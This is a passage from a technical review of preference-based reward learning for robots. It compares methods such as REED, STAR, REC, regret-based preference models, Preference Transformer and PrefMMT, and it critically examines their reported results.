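|---|---|---|---|
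| Two-legged walking | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Four-legged walking | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Running | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

REED helped a lot when comparisons were scarce, but it matched PEBBLE's 500-comparison score on only one of the three tasks. In the paper's abstract, REED reaches 83% of the reference score on four-legged walking, but in the results that 0.83 belongs to a competing method, Meta-Reward-Net. The version of REED in the table failed completely on two arm tasks. A variant trained to pick out the true next state from a batch of candidates did better on those tasks and beat PEBBLE in three of four conditions, but it scored only 0.31 on four-legged walking with 50 comparisons.

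The same experiments cast doubt on SURF's gains. SURF scored 0.47 to PEBBLE's 0.21 on two-legged walking with 50 comparisons, but only 0.56 to PEBBLE's 0.86 on running with 500.

### Clips of runs that never happened

Liu and colleagues train a network to predict how each action will change the robot's state. A planner uses this *learned dynamics model* to simulate many sequences of actions, keeps those with the highest predicted reward, and tries variations on them. The annotator compares clips of the simulated runs, both good and bad. A coffee robot could learn that people dislike a particular swing past the face without ever performing it.

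In a simple simulated maze, with 60 scripted answers for each method, this approach reached the goal every time after 30 training runs, while PEBBLE needed 200. But the robot had first made 1,000 runs to learn the dynamics, and PEBBLE had made 150 to explore, so the totals are 1,030 and 350. With 80 answers, a simulated arm using this approach scratched an itch better after 8 training runs than PEBBLE's arm did after 100, but it had first needed 2,500 runs to learn the dynamics.

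The approach did better in a maze that the robot saw only through camera images. With 1,000 answers and a total of 2,800 runs, it succeeded 25% of the time, and adding ten demonstrations raised this to 69%. PEBBLE never succeeded, even with 8,300 runs. Both methods always received the same number of answers, so these experiments mainly show a way to reduce the number of runs. The dynamics model doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so a household could train it once and reuse it for several people who each want their coffee carried differently.

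### Limiting overconfidence

A large network can fit 100 answers perfectly and still give poor rewards for everything else. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, limit this by softening the labels. Instead of training the model to predict the annotator's choice with certainty, they train it to predict the choice with probability $1-\varepsilon$. For a single comparison, the loss is then lowest when the gap between the two totals is

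$$R(A) - R(B) = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the best gap is about 2.2, and with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it is about 4.6. The gap has no such limit with ordinary labels or with Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers. Bai and colleagues found that the best value of $\varepsilon$ was larger on tasks with few answers than on tasks with many.

STAR also fits a second, more conservative value function using only actions in the replay buffer, and it penalises the policy for departing from actions with high values under this function. On a running task, SURF overestimated values by 32%, Meta-Reward-Net by 25% and STAR by 7%. On a window-opening task with 100 answers, the success rate was 65% for the full method, 50% without the softened labels, 41% without the policy penalty, and 10% without either.

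Bai and colleagues tested the methods on six simulated tasks, with between 100 and 4,000 scripted answers each. STAR averaged 94% of the score of a robot trained on the task reward, compared with 70% for Meta-Reward-Net, 53% for PEBBLE and 43% for SURF, which was designed to improve on PEBBLE. Developers of rival methods ran both of the later comparisons and may have tuned SURF less carefully than their own work, but SURF's advantage doesn't carry over to every task and budget.

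The offline tests used answers that Kim and colleagues had collected from real people, on standard benchmarks that some researchers consider a poor test of reward models. Bai and colleagues claim an improvement of 29.7% over the best earlier methods. Their detailed results show a much smaller lead over the closest rival, about 5% on maze tasks (58.7 to 55.9) and about 3% on hopping and walking (91.5 to 88.7). The scores on individual tasks varied by more than these leads. On arm tasks, STAR scored 77.0, below the 79.3 scored by a method without a separate reward model.

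### Scripted teachers

Researchers call the programs behind most of these label counts *scripted teachers*. They answer instantly, and the task reward that they use also provides a true score for the finished policy. The usual version never makes a mistake. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with six teachers, five of which depart from this ideal:

- **Oracle** always picks the clip with the higher total.
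- **Stochastic** answers at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so it makes more mistakes on close pairs.
- **Mistake** gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is.
- **Skip** declines to answer if neither clip earns enough reward.
- **Equal** calls a tie when the totals are close. In *RIME* (2024), a later study of wrong labels, "close" means within a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over the same number of steps.
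- **Myopic** gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next one. In a 50-step clip, the first step counts for about 0.6% as much as the last.

On two walking tasks and two arm tasks, PEBBLE usually beat the updated 2017 method. Both methods did fairly well with correct answers but often did poorly with the Mistake and Stochastic teachers. On four-legged walking, the Equal and Skip teachers were more useful than the Oracle. One likely reason is that the Oracle must choose even between two clips of almost the same quality, and the reward model then learns to give them different rewards.

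All six teachers still judge a clip by adding up its task reward, so success with them, like success with the 2017 program, is weak evidence that a method works well with people. A scripted teacher can also compare two clips of indistinct limb movements as easily as two clips that clearly show a robot carrying something, so a method of choosing pairs may look efficient even if it produces questions that no person could answer.

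The errors are also unrealistic. The Mistake teacher gets each pair wrong independently, so its errors average out over enough answers. But a person who can't see spills when the camera is behind the arm would misjudge the same kind of clip every time, and more of their answers would only reinforce the reward model's error of scoring spills as acceptable.

### A drone that learned to fly loops

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, tested human comparisons on a real 220-gram drone with four rotors. The main task was the powerloop, a continuous series of vertical loops. As a baseline, they also wrote a reward by hand that increased with speed along a circle, with penalties for leaving the circle's plane and for jerky commands.

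Their method, *Reward Ensemble under Confidence* (REC), uses five reward networks. At each step, the average of their outputs is the estimated reward, and the spread between them is a measure of uncertainty. Adding up the steps gives each clip a total $\mu$ with an uncertainty $\sigma$, and the preference model becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

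Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the totals, relative to the uncertainty, into a probability. If the totals are 5 and 3 and each has an uncertainty of 1, A has a 92% chance of being preferred. If each has an uncertainty of 3, the chance drops to 68%. The formula treats the errors at different steps as independent, which is doubtful because a network that overestimates the reward at one instant of a loop will probably overestimate it at the next. The true uncertainty is therefore likely to be larger.

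The method also gives the drone a random bonus that tends to be larger where the networks disagree, which encourages it to try manoeuvres that the reward model can't yet score reliably. Before each round of retraining, the method resets the network that did worst on the newest answers, which keeps the networks from all converging on the same outputs.

With 1,000 scripted answers in simulation, the standard method (the updated 2017 one) earned 55.2% as much task reward as a policy trained on the hand-written reward, and REC earned 88.4%. These figures come from the best point in each of only three training runs, and the runs varied a lot. The policy trained on the hand-written reward averaged 432 with a standard deviation of 191, REC averaged 382 with 81, and the standard method averaged 239 with 157. It is also unclear how much each part of REC contributes. Adding the bonus without the network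 resets lowered the average from 281 to 154, although the same bonus helped on a simulated walking task. The full combination seems to learn more reliably than the standard method, but three runs are too few to tell by how much.

A person then replaced the program, watched 1,064 pairs of 1.25-second clips, and gave 1,000 usable answers. Including the training in between, this took 4 hours and 43 minutes, or about 17 seconds per usable answer.

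Leaving out ties, the annotator preferred the clip with the higher hand-written reward in only 561 of 924 pairs (60.7%), when chance would give about 50%. The annotator had written that reward, so they knew what it was meant to achieve. Merk and colleagues conclude that the formula missed qualities such as smoothness and timing, which is plausible. But the figure covers one formula, one manoeuvre and one person, and without repeated questions we can't tell how often that person would have contradicted their own choices. The method also chose some pairs because its networks' predictions differed, and those were probably harder to judge than average.

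All the policies were trained in simulation and flew the real drone without further training. Every version completed continuous loops, including the standard method with its much lower simulated score, so the real flights don't show that REC was necessary. With the same settings, the drone also learned a vertical figure-eight from human comparisons, with no hand-written reward. Merk and colleagues illustrate the flights with photographs and video but report no ratings from independent viewers. The main reason for asking a person was to get loops that look better than the formula's, and without such ratings it is still an open question whether they do.

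## Do people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards?

People probably don't judge a clip by the sum of its rewards alone. In experiments with a simple driving game, they also considered where a clip started and where it was heading, and a preference model that included both predicted their choices better than the sum alone did. That model scores a clip by its *regret*, meaning how far the decisions in it fall short of the best possible ones. W. Bradley Knox, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed it in 2022 in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*.

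### Two clips with the same total

Suppose the coffee arm loses 1 point for every step until the cup reaches the table. Two clips, each two steps long, start with the cup five steps from the table. In clip A the arm moves towards the table and ends three steps away, while in clip B it moves away from the table and ends seven steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the summing rule predicts that annotators will pick each one half the time, but most people would presumably pick A.

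The clips differ in how much work remains afterwards. Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of state $s$ under the best possible policy, which in this example is minus the number of steps left. If actions have predictable results, the regret of clip A is

$$\text{regret}(A) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[R(A) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big]$$

The part in square brackets is the best total still possible after the arm has done what the clip shows. Clip A has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, because the arm wasted no steps. Clip B has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, because the arm will now need at least four more steps in total than if it had moved optimally from the start.

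The regret model keeps the logistic form of the Bradley-Terry formula but favours the clip with the lower regret:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\text{regret}(A)-\text{regret}(B)\big)}$$

For these two clips it predicts that an annotator will pick A about 98% of the time.

The value of the last state accounts for where a clip is heading, and the value of the first state adjusts for a bad start. The 2022 paper illustrates both with two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash, so the car has lost no points yet. In the other, the car is about to crash but steers away and only scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher partial return because the scrape loses points. The second has the lower regret, provided that a scrape was the best result still possible.

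The regret model assumes that annotators make allowance for a bad starting position. If they instead prefer the clip with the better starting position, a possibility raised in the first section, the model will give a wrong account of their answers.

Regret and partial return predict the same preference when two clips start in the same state, run until the task ends and involve no randomness. The choice between them therefore matters most for short clips cut from the middle of a run, the kind annotators usually compare.

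### Good decisions and good luck

The formula above fails when the same action can turn out well or badly. Suppose the arm can take a slow route to the table, which scores −6, or a shortcut past someone's elbow. The shortcut scores −3 if the person sits still and −13 if they move and the coffee spills, and the two are equally likely. The shortcut averages −8, so the slow route is the better decision and $V^*$ is −6.

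If the person happens to sit still, the formula gives the shortcut a regret of −6 − (−3) = −3, which would make it better than perfect. If the person moves, it gives a regret of 7. To remove the effect of luck, the researchers judge each action by its expected result:

$$\text{regret}(A) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. The shortcut now has a regret of −6 − (−8) = 2, whether or not the person moved. When nothing is random, this formula gives the same regret as the simpler one, because the values of the states in the middle of the clip cancel out.

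An annotator who sees a risky shortcut succeed may prefer it to the slow route, because it was quick and nothing went wrong. The general formula assumes the annotator will recognise the shortcut as a bad decision that turned out well. The researchers suspect that annotators can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that their training and the wording of the question affect which.

### What perfect answers would reveal

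Suppose annotators follow a preference model exactly and compare every possible pair of clips of a given length, as many times as we like. The preference model is *identifiable* if every reward that best fits their answers has the same optimal policies as their true reward. If it is not, the robot may learn the wrong behaviour even from unlimited answers.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves that the regret model is identifiable. A clip has zero regret if every action in it is one of the best available, and positive regret otherwise. The clips at the top of the annotators' ranking are therefore exactly those that contain only best actions. Since the annotators have compared every possible clip, the top clips together show every best action in every state. Any reward that reproduces the annotators' answers must put the same clips at the top, so it must make the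 same actions best. The proof uses only the ranking, so it still holds if annotators sometimes make mistakes, as long as they pick the clip with lower regret more than half the time.

Partial return has no such guarantee. One problem arises when annotators never make mistakes. Suppose a robot can decline a gamble and get 0, or accept it and either win 11 or lose 10, with equal chances. Accepting is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot should accept. If the prize were 9, accepting would be worth −0.5, so the robot should decline. But annotators who always pick the clip with the higher total will prefer winning to declining, and declining to losing, with either prize. No algorithm could work out from these identical answers whether the robot should gamble. Annotators who judged by regret would prefer accepting to declining if the prize was 11, and declining to accepting if it was 9, whether the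 clip of accepting showed a win or a loss.

Annotators' mistakes would solve this in principle, as they do in Skalse and colleagues' proof. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an annotator would mistakenly choose declining over winning about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize was 11, and about once in 8,100 if it was 9. Telling the two prizes apart would take tens of thousands of answers about a single pair, from people whose mistakes fit the formula exactly.

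The same problem can arise even when luck plays no part, if the clips are too short. Suppose the arm can finish in one step that loses 3 points or take a detour of two steps that each lose fewer. If each step of the detour loses 1 point, the detour is better, but if each loses 2 points, the single step is better. In one-step clips, annotators who judge by reward will prefer a step of the detour in both cases.

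Runs of different lengths cause trouble even when annotators make mistakes. Under the summing rule, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the difference between the totals of two equally long clips, so comparing them can't reveal the constant. This does no harm if all runs are equally long, but the coffee run ends when the cup reaches the table. If we add 2 to the reward of −1 per step, every step earns a point, and the best policy is to hover beside the table forever. If annotators judged clips by regret instead, the extra 2 points would change which actions are best, and therefore which clips they prefer. Many researchers avoid the problem by making every run the same length. Comparing a clip that ends early with one that doesn't also helps, because the constant no longer cancels.

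Comparisons of one-step clips also can't reveal the discount factor, which only affects later steps. Suppose a robot can have 1 point now or 2 points three steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later points are worth 1.46, so the robot should wait, but with 0.7 they are worth only 0.69, so it should take the 1 point now. Under the summing rule, people would give the same answers about one-step clips in both cases. This matters less for robots than for chatbots, where annotators usually compare single replies, because clips of robots tend to have many steps and an engineer normally chooses the discount factor.

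### The delivery game

The proofs show that people's answers would be more informative if they judged clips by regret, but not that people actually judge them that way. To test this, the researchers built a game in which a van drives on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either ends the run. Each move loses 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin on a square adds a point and a roadblock takes one away. Participants learned these rules with the points expressed as money, drove the van themselves in practice rounds, and then compared pairs of clips, most of them three moves long.

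The researchers recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They discarded the answers of 58 people who did badly on a test of the rules and another 35 who at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. The remaining 50 people gave 1,812 answers.

Since the researchers had set the rewards themselves, they could calculate the partial return and the regret of every clip and check which one predicted people's choices better. They let each preference model adjust only the overall scale of the rewards, and measured its average cross-entropy loss on answers that they had kept out of the fitting:

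| Preference model | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Guessing (50% for each clip) | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

A loss of 0.57 means that the regret model typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return. These figures are low partly because the loss for a tie can't go below 0.69. Even so, regret describes these people better than partial return does, but not especially well.

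In a more direct test, the researchers took pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return and checked whether people's choices still depended on how much the van's position had improved or worsened. They did, with rank correlations of at least 0.3. If people had judged by the sum alone, the change in position would have made no difference.

However, the researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which the two models disagree. This makes it easier to tell the models apart, but it exaggerates how much the choice between them would matter for an ordinary set of clips.

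### Learning a reward from regret

The researchers also used each preference model to learn a reward from the participants' answers, then tested the best policy for that reward in the game. Learning a reward is harder with the regret model because regret depends on the best policy, which can change every time the computer updates the reward. Recomputing that policy after each update would be very slow.

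They avoided this with a library of ready-made policies. For each policy and each starting square, the computer records how many road squares, brick squares, coins and so on the van will encounter. These counts are known as *successor features*. After an update, the computer multiplies each policy's counts by the new rewards, adds up the results, and uses the highest total across the policies as an estimate of $V^*$. Suppose one policy reaches the destination over 8 road squares and another over 5 brick squares. If the reward is −1 for each road square and −2 for each brick square, the first policy is better and the estimate is −8. If an update changes the reward for brick to −1.5, the second policy is better and the estimate becomes −7.5.

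With between about 180 and 1,812 answers, both preference models always led to near-optimal policies, though those from the regret model usually scored a little higher. With between about 18 and 90 answers, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often. The researchers also used a program to give answers in 100 randomly generated versions of the game. Each preference model learned from answers that followed its own rule exactly, and the regret model did better at every number of answers.

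The researchers were fairly generous to partial return, the summing rule, in the comparison with human answers. After the first 1,437 answers, policies learned with partial return were always worse than moving at random. The researchers then collected another 375 answers solely to help it, using pairs in which one clip ended early. As the proofs suggest, such pairs help to determine the unknown constant.

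This game is much simpler than controlling a robot arm. Its reward had only six weights, one for each feature of the game, and the library of policies depends on having such features. A neural network that scores joint angles and camera images has no features that are so easy to count. Fitting the regret model was also slower and less stable, so the researchers kept the reward from the point in training where the loss was lowest.

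The participants also differed from typical annotators in that they had played the game, knew the exact rewards, and had learned that the goal was to make as much money as possible. This may have encouraged them to think about what would happen after the clip, whereas the 2017 contractors' instructions encouraged them to consider only what happened in it.

Regret also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it. The researchers designed the game so that bad moves would be obvious but the best move would often be hard to find. The regret model did well even though people couldn't always recognise the best move. But someone watching an arm with seven joints may have no idea whether a better movement was possible. The human judgements in Kim and colleagues' maze task hint that looking ahead matters with robots too.

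### Why the summing rule often works anyway

If people judge by regret, it is surprising that so many robots have learned successfully from methods that assume they don't. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. It starts from the *optimal advantage* of an action, which measures how much worse the action is than the best one available:

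$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

The best action has an optimal advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative one. A clip's regret is minus the sum of its optimal advantages, so we can write the regret model as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\Big(\sum_t A^*(s_t^B,a_t^B) - \sum_t A^*(s_t^A,a_t^A)\Big)}$$

This is the usual summing formula with optimal advantages in place of rewards. Fitting one number per step to regret-based answers will therefore produce estimates of the optimal advantage, which the programmer will mistake for rewards.

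In the example at the start of this section, a step towards the table and a step away from it both have a true reward of −1. If annotators judge by regret, the fitted number is 0 for the step towards the table and −2 for the step away. A robot trained on these numbers still learns the right behaviour, because its highest possible total is 0, which it can get only by always taking the best action. It should also learn faster, because the score for each step shows whether the action was right, so the robot doesn't have to discover the consequences by trial and error. Knox and colleagues confirmed this in simulated grids, where a standard algorithm learned faster from advantages estimated from 100,000 error-free, scripted answers than from the true reward.

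The unknown constant can still make the robot learn the wrong behaviour. Suppose the estimates are all too high by 1.5, so a step towards the table earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5. The arm can then step forward and back forever, gaining one point each time, and never deliver the coffee. If the estimates are too low, a robot that should keep going, such as one balancing a tray, may instead learn to end the run as soon as it can.

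Knox and colleagues compared two uses of the same estimates in 1,080 simulated runs. In one, they treated the estimates as rewards and found the best policy for them. In the other, the policy took the action with the highest estimate in each state, so adding a constant to every estimate made no difference. The results differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the difference matched what they had predicted from whether the highest-scoring loop gained or lost points.

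One way to reduce the bias is to let clips continue after the task ends, with the finished state repeating and earning nothing. This gives the estimates a fixed reference point, because a finished task must be worth 0. In the experiments, it brought the highest estimate in each state closer to 0 but didn't remove the bias completely. Knox and colleagues warn against concluding that the summing rule is safe.

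Always taking the action with the highest estimate avoids the problem and makes the reinforcement learning step unnecessary. Contrastive Preference Learning builds on the regret model to learn a policy directly from comparisons. However, a true reward can be more useful when circumstances change. If someone puts a chair in the way, a penalty of 1 per step still favours the quickest route around it. The estimated advantages still favour moving straight towards the table, because they describe the best actions in a room without the chair.

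All the answers in this follow-up came from a program that judged by regret, and the tasks were small grids. The experiments show that the summing rule can work well even when annotators don't follow it. But the human annotators of 2017 may have judged partly by the sum, so the experiments don't establish why the rule worked with them.

### Can annotators learn to fit the model?

Researchers can also reduce the mismatch by getting annotators to judge in the way that the preference model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this with the delivery game. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

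In one experiment, people saw either the partial return or the regret of each clip while comparing them, without being told to use it. In another, people learned to calculate one of these figures, practised with feedback, and were then asked which clip had the higher score. A third experiment changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

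The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the intended rule, first for a control group and then for the people the researchers had tried to influence. The rule here always picks the clip with the higher partial return or the lower regret.

| Method | Partial return: control, influenced | Regret: control, influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Display the figure | 48.6%, 75.3% | 55.9%, 75.8% |
| Train people | 53.7%, 75.5% | 68.8%, 75.4% |
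| Train people, then switch to a new game | 60.0%, 86.3% | 72.9%, 72.6% |
| Change the question | 54.8%, 65.2% | 69.9%, 68.7% |

Showing people the figures had a large effect, but it requires knowing the true reward, and then there is no need to learn one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present it only as a proof of concept. Training also worked, but it is debatable whether the trained people were still expressing preferences, since those who had learned about partial return were answering an arithmetic question about which path had the "highest score so far".

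In practice, nobody knows the true reward of the task that matters, so a more realistic test is whether the training carries over to a new task. When people moved on to a spaceship game with different rewards, the training for partial return still had a strong effect, but the training for regret had none. People who had learned about regret found it harder to concentrate and were less confident in their calculations, so they may have been tired.

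Changing the question moved people towards partial return by about 10 percentage points but had no clear effect on regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also changed the question in a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place. Agreement with regret fell from 65.9% to 61.2% when they asked about better decision-making, but the difference was not statistically significant.

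Some of the most useful evidence comes from the control groups, whose answers the researchers didn't try to influence. Regret matched these answers better than partial return did in all four experiments in the table, by 7 to 15 percentage points. In all but the first experiment, most clips showed random moves, so the result doesn't depend on choosing pairs that separate the two models, as the 2022 result partly did. However, it doesn't independently confirm the 2022 result, because all four researchers had worked on that study and the games were much alike.

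Each group contained only 9 or 10 people, except in the experiment with displayed figures, which had about 40 per group. The statistical tests treated every answer as a separate observation, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is if people differ consistently in how they answer. The researchers also discarded data from 19 of the 49 people in the main training experiment and 33 of the 60 in the experiment with changed questions, mostly for the same kinds of error as in 2022.

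Rewards learned from the influenced answers with the matching preference model usually led to better policies too. An exception came in the main training experiment, where answers from people trained to use partial return led to poor policies. The clips included too few pairs in which one run ended early, and adding 50 scripted answers about such pairs improved the results. In the spaceship game, training people to use regret led to better policies even though it hadn't brought their answers any closer to the regret model. Closer agreement with the model therefore can't explain the improvement, which may have been chance because the groups were so small.

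One objection is that all this changes the person to suit the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward. Their experiments can't test this claim, because the researchers supplied the reward and taught it to every participant. Participants had no wishes of their own about where the delivery van should go, but the people at the table do have wishes about their coffee. Someone trained to add up points might mark down a carry that they would have been happy with, and the robot would learn from that judgement.

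Annotators always need some instructions, and no wording is perfectly neutral. The 2017 contractors' instructions pushed them towards partial return, whether or not anyone intended it. If some influence is unavoidable, it seems safer to encourage a way of judging that people already accept. After the main training experiment, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, and the average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues name robotics as a field for future experiments, but their results suggest that getting people to judge by regret may be difficult. Training and rewording had the largest effects for partial return, the rule that people agreed with less, and did little to bring them closer to regret.

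## Do some moments in a clip count for more than others?

Some moments in a clip probably do count for more than others. Someone who watches a robot drop a cup will probably give that moment more weight than each uneventful moment before it. Two reward models, Preference Transformer and PrefMMT, can weight moments differently, and in simulation they have mostly led to better policies than the summing rule. It is much less certain that they do better because they match human judgement, because some of the gain also appears when a program compares the clips instead of a person, and robots can learn some of the test tasks even from a wrong reward.

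### The case against equal, separate steps

Annotators watch a clip in order, so what happens early can change how they judge what comes later. Suppose they want the one-legged Hopper to turn over twice in each jump. When the robot is upside down, its joint angles and speeds may be almost the same in both turns, so a Markovian reward has to score the two moments alike. An engineer could add a count of turns to the state, but would have to know in advance which parts of the past matter. A non-Markovian reward takes the earlier steps as input.

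*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) similarly assumes that a person's decision to step in and correct the robot depends on the robot's motion so far, not only on its current position.

People may also give some moments more weight. Kim and colleagues, who developed Preference Transformer, cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work as evidence that remarkable moments strongly affect how people evaluate past experiences. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which video-game players reacted more slowly and moved their eyes more in situations that could lead to a large reward or penalty. Both lines of research make unequal weights plausible, but neither is about comparing clips of robots, so we can't use them to determine what the weights should be.

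A small example shows how much weights can matter. In clip A, the coffee arm makes two smooth movements and then drops the cup, for rewards of 0.6, 0.6 and −0.9. In clip B, it carries the cup slowly and clumsily, for rewards of 0.1, 0.1 and 0. If every step has a weight of one third, the clips score 0.10 and 0.07, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a 51% chance of being preferred. Now suppose the drop has a weight of 0.6 and the two smooth movements have weights of 0.2 each. Clip A then scores

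$$0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times (-0.9) = -0.30$$

If the weights for B stay equal, A's chance falls to 41%. The rewards haven't changed, but the formula now gives a higher chance to the clip in which the cup survives.

### A network with a memory

A recurrent network can make rewards depend on history. It processes a clip one step at a time and keeps a list of numbers as its memory. At each step, it updates the memory with the new state and action, then computes a reward from the result. The usual version is the *long short-term memory* network, or LSTM, in which learned gates control how much old information to keep and how much new information to add. If the cup was full at step 3 and is half empty at step 40, the memory can still contain the earlier level, so the network can penalise the spill.

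Early and colleagues designed an LSTM reward model in 2022 to predict the return of a whole trajectory, and Kim and colleagues adapted it to learn from comparisons. The model takes history into account, but it still adds up the rewards with equal weights, so it can make a striking moment count for more only by giving it a larger reward. The LSTM also has to retain information from step 3 through 37 updates for it to affect the reward at step 40.

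### Preference Transformer

A *transformer*, the kind of network behind most language models, avoids this relay. It uses *attention*, a calculation that lets each item in a sequence draw directly on the others, in proportions that the network learns. Preference Transformer processes a clip in four stages:

1. **Encode the steps.** The network turns each state and each action into a list of 256 numbers and adds a code for its place in the clip. Kim and colleagues used three-second clips of 100 steps, so each clip becomes 200 lists.
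2. **Add the history.** A *causal* attention layer updates each list with information from the same step and earlier ones. A mask blocks everything later. The result for each step is a summary of the clip up to that point.
3. **Compute the rewards.** A simple layer turns each summary into a single number, the reward $\hat r_t$. Since the summary depends on what came before, the reward does too.
4. **Compute the weights.** A second attention layer works in both directions, so each step can draw on later steps as well as earlier ones. A step's importance weight is the average share of attention that it receives from all the steps in the clip.

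For the fourth stage, the network turns each summary into two more lists of numbers, a *query* $q_t$ and a *key* $k_t$. The share of attention that step $i$ gives to step $t$ depends on how well the query of one matches the key of the other:

$$a_{i,t} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_t)}{\sum_{u=1}^{H} \exp(q_i \cdot k_u)} \qquad\qquad w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} a_{i,t}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in the clip. The shares that each step gives out add up to 1. For the clip with the dropped cup, they might look like this:

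| | To the first movement | To the second movement | To the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first movement | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| From the second movement | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| From the drop | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Average (importance weight) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The clip's score is the sum of its rewards multiplied by their weights, and the preference model uses these scores in place of partial returns:

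$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\Big(\sum_t w_t^B\, \hat r_t^B - \sum_t w_t^A\, \hat r_t^A\Big)}$$

The second attention layer works in both directions, so later events can give an earlier moment more weight. For example, a loose grip may look harmless until the cup falls. The network learns the rewards and weights together using the usual cross-entropy loss, without labels for which moments mattered.

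### What happens to the weights?

The policy never receives the importance weights. When the computer scores recorded steps for reinforcement learning, it gives the network the last 100 steps and keeps only the reward for the most recent one. This can undo what the weights were for, as two ways of fitting clip A show:

| Weights | Rewards | Clip score | Total reward without weights |
|---|---|---|---|
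| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6, −0.9 | −0.30 | 0.3 |
| One third each | 0.36, 0.36, −1.62 | −0.30 | −0.9 |

Both versions predict a 41% chance that the annotator will pick A. Clip B has a total reward of 0.2. But with the rewards in the first row, the policy gets more reward by imitating clip A and dropping the cup, even though the model predicts that people are more likely to prefer clip B. With the rewards in the second row, it gets more by imitating clip B. The loss is the same for both rows. Kim and colleagues suggest using the weights in reinforcement learning as future work.

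The rewards also depend on history, but the policy chooses actions from the current state alone. A half-full cup may earn a good or a bad reward depending on how it got that way, so the learning algorithm can receive different rewards for what looks like the same situation. To supply a little history, Kim and colleagues tried adding the previous step's predicted reward to the inputs of the policy and the value functions. Average scores fell from 49.4 to 37.8 in mazes and from 83.7 to 76.9 on hopping and walking. They suspect this happened because the algorithm's settings had been tuned for ordinary states.

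### PrefMMT

Zhao and colleagues built PrefMMT on the idea that states and actions are different kinds of information and that people judge how the two fit together. An annotator watching a gripper, for example, may care how its force relates to the way an object bends. The network works as follows:

1. **Separate the sequences.** It splits the clip into a sequence of states and a sequence of actions, converts both into lists of numbers of the same length, and adds a code for time.
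2. **Apply attention within each sequence.** A three-layer causal transformer processes the states, and another processes the actions. For the coffee arm, one could pick up a tilt that has been growing for half a second, and the other a run of jerky commands.
3. **Apply attention between the sequences.** In *cross-attention*, each state draws on the current and earlier actions, and each action draws on the current and earlier states.
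4. **Combine the results.** After some further processing, the network averages the two outputs to get one reward per step. The sum of these rewards is the clip's score in the Bradley-Terry formula.

For the states, the cross-attention is

$$Z^{S} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q^{S}(K^{A})^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V^{A}$$

$Q^S$ contains the queries from the states, $K^A$ the keys from the actions, and $V^A$ the information that the actions pass on. The length of a key is $d$. The softmax function turns match scores into shares that add up to 1. For example, scores of 0, 1 and 2 for the three actions so far become shares of 9%, 24% and 67%. The mask $M$ gives every later action a share of zero. The formula for the actions is the same, with states and actions swapped.

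To illustrate the purpose of this stage, Zhao and colleagues describe a pick-and-place task in which people prefer a smooth, arcing movement if the object is fragile but accept a direct path if it is sturdy. The reward for the same movement should therefore depend on the object. Their experiments did not test this example, since none of the tasks involved fragile objects. Other models could also learn such a rule. Even a Markovian reward takes both the state and the action as input, and Preference Transformer's causal layer can already combine any action with any earlier state. PrefMMT adds a fixed order, in which the network first extracts patterns within each sequence and then combines them.

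PrefMMT has no separate importance weights. Zhao and colleagues argue that its attention layers do the weighting internally, so that a striking moment can get a larger reward or penalty. The policy therefore trains on the same kind of reward that the model fitted to people's answers. The drawback is that all the attention is causal, meaning that a moment's reward can depend only on that moment and earlier ones, so a loose grip can't count for more because the cup falls a second later.

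Once trained, PrefMMT, like Preference Transformer, takes a sliding window of recent steps at each time step, and only the last reward it outputs is kept. But during training, the rewards at every position in the clip contribute to the score, including early ones for which the network has hardly any history.

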